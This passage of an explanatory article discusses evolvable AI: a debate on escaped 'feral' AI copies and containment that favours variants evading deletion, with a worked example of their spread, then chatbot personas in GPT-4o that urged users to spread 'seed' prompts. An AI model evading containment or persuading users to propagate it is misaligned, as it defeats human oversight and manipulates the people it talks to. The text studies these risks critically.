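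Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, through an accident or malice, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Müller and his co-authors warn that imperfect containment would favour systems that evade it. Suppose defenders delete 99% of ordinary escaped copies every month but only 90% of a rare variant that hides better, and both types reproduce equally fast. If the variant started as one copy in a million, it would make up half the population after six months, because it survives ten times as often. But it would still die out unless its survivors could multiply tenfold every month. Containment could therefore work even while favouring evasion, as long as defenders deleted evasive copies faster than those copies could replace themselves.

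The dispute continued in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying affordable measures against serious or irreversible harm. They want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under central human control, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary says must be "absolute and complete". Such control would be hard to reconcile with open-weight models. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

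### Personas that users spread

The closest observed case of an AI trait spreading by copying involves prompts rather than weights. "The Rise of Parasitic AI", which Adele Lopez published on the online forum LessWrong in September 2025, describes personas (characters that a chatbot keeps up over a long conversation) that had been appearing since about April of that year, mostly in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They often talked about spirals and AI awakening, and some encouraged users to spread the persona. Users posted prompts known as "seeds", meant to bring out the same persona in someone else's chatbot, sometimes one made by a different company. Some also published text hoping that future models would learn from it.

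Seeds would be under selection if more people reposted the more persuasive ones and later versions kept whatever made them persuasive. The persona would not need to be able to copy itself, much as the parasites in Tierra relied on their neighbours' copying code, and the underlying model would not need to want anything.

Lopez's evidence can't establish that this happened. She worked from examples people had posted online, which leave out personas that never spread beyond private conversations. The personas' similarity doesn't prove a common origin either. Two people who never shared a prompt might meet similar characters because they used the same model or steered it towards the same subjects. To demonstrate selection, a researcher would have to track particular seeds from user to user, compare how far they spread, and check whether the successful ones kept their appeal as people edited them.

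OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but restored it for paying customers within days after many users complained. The company withdrew it again in February 2026. Users' attachment had kept the model in service for another six months, but OpenAI still decided when to stop running it.
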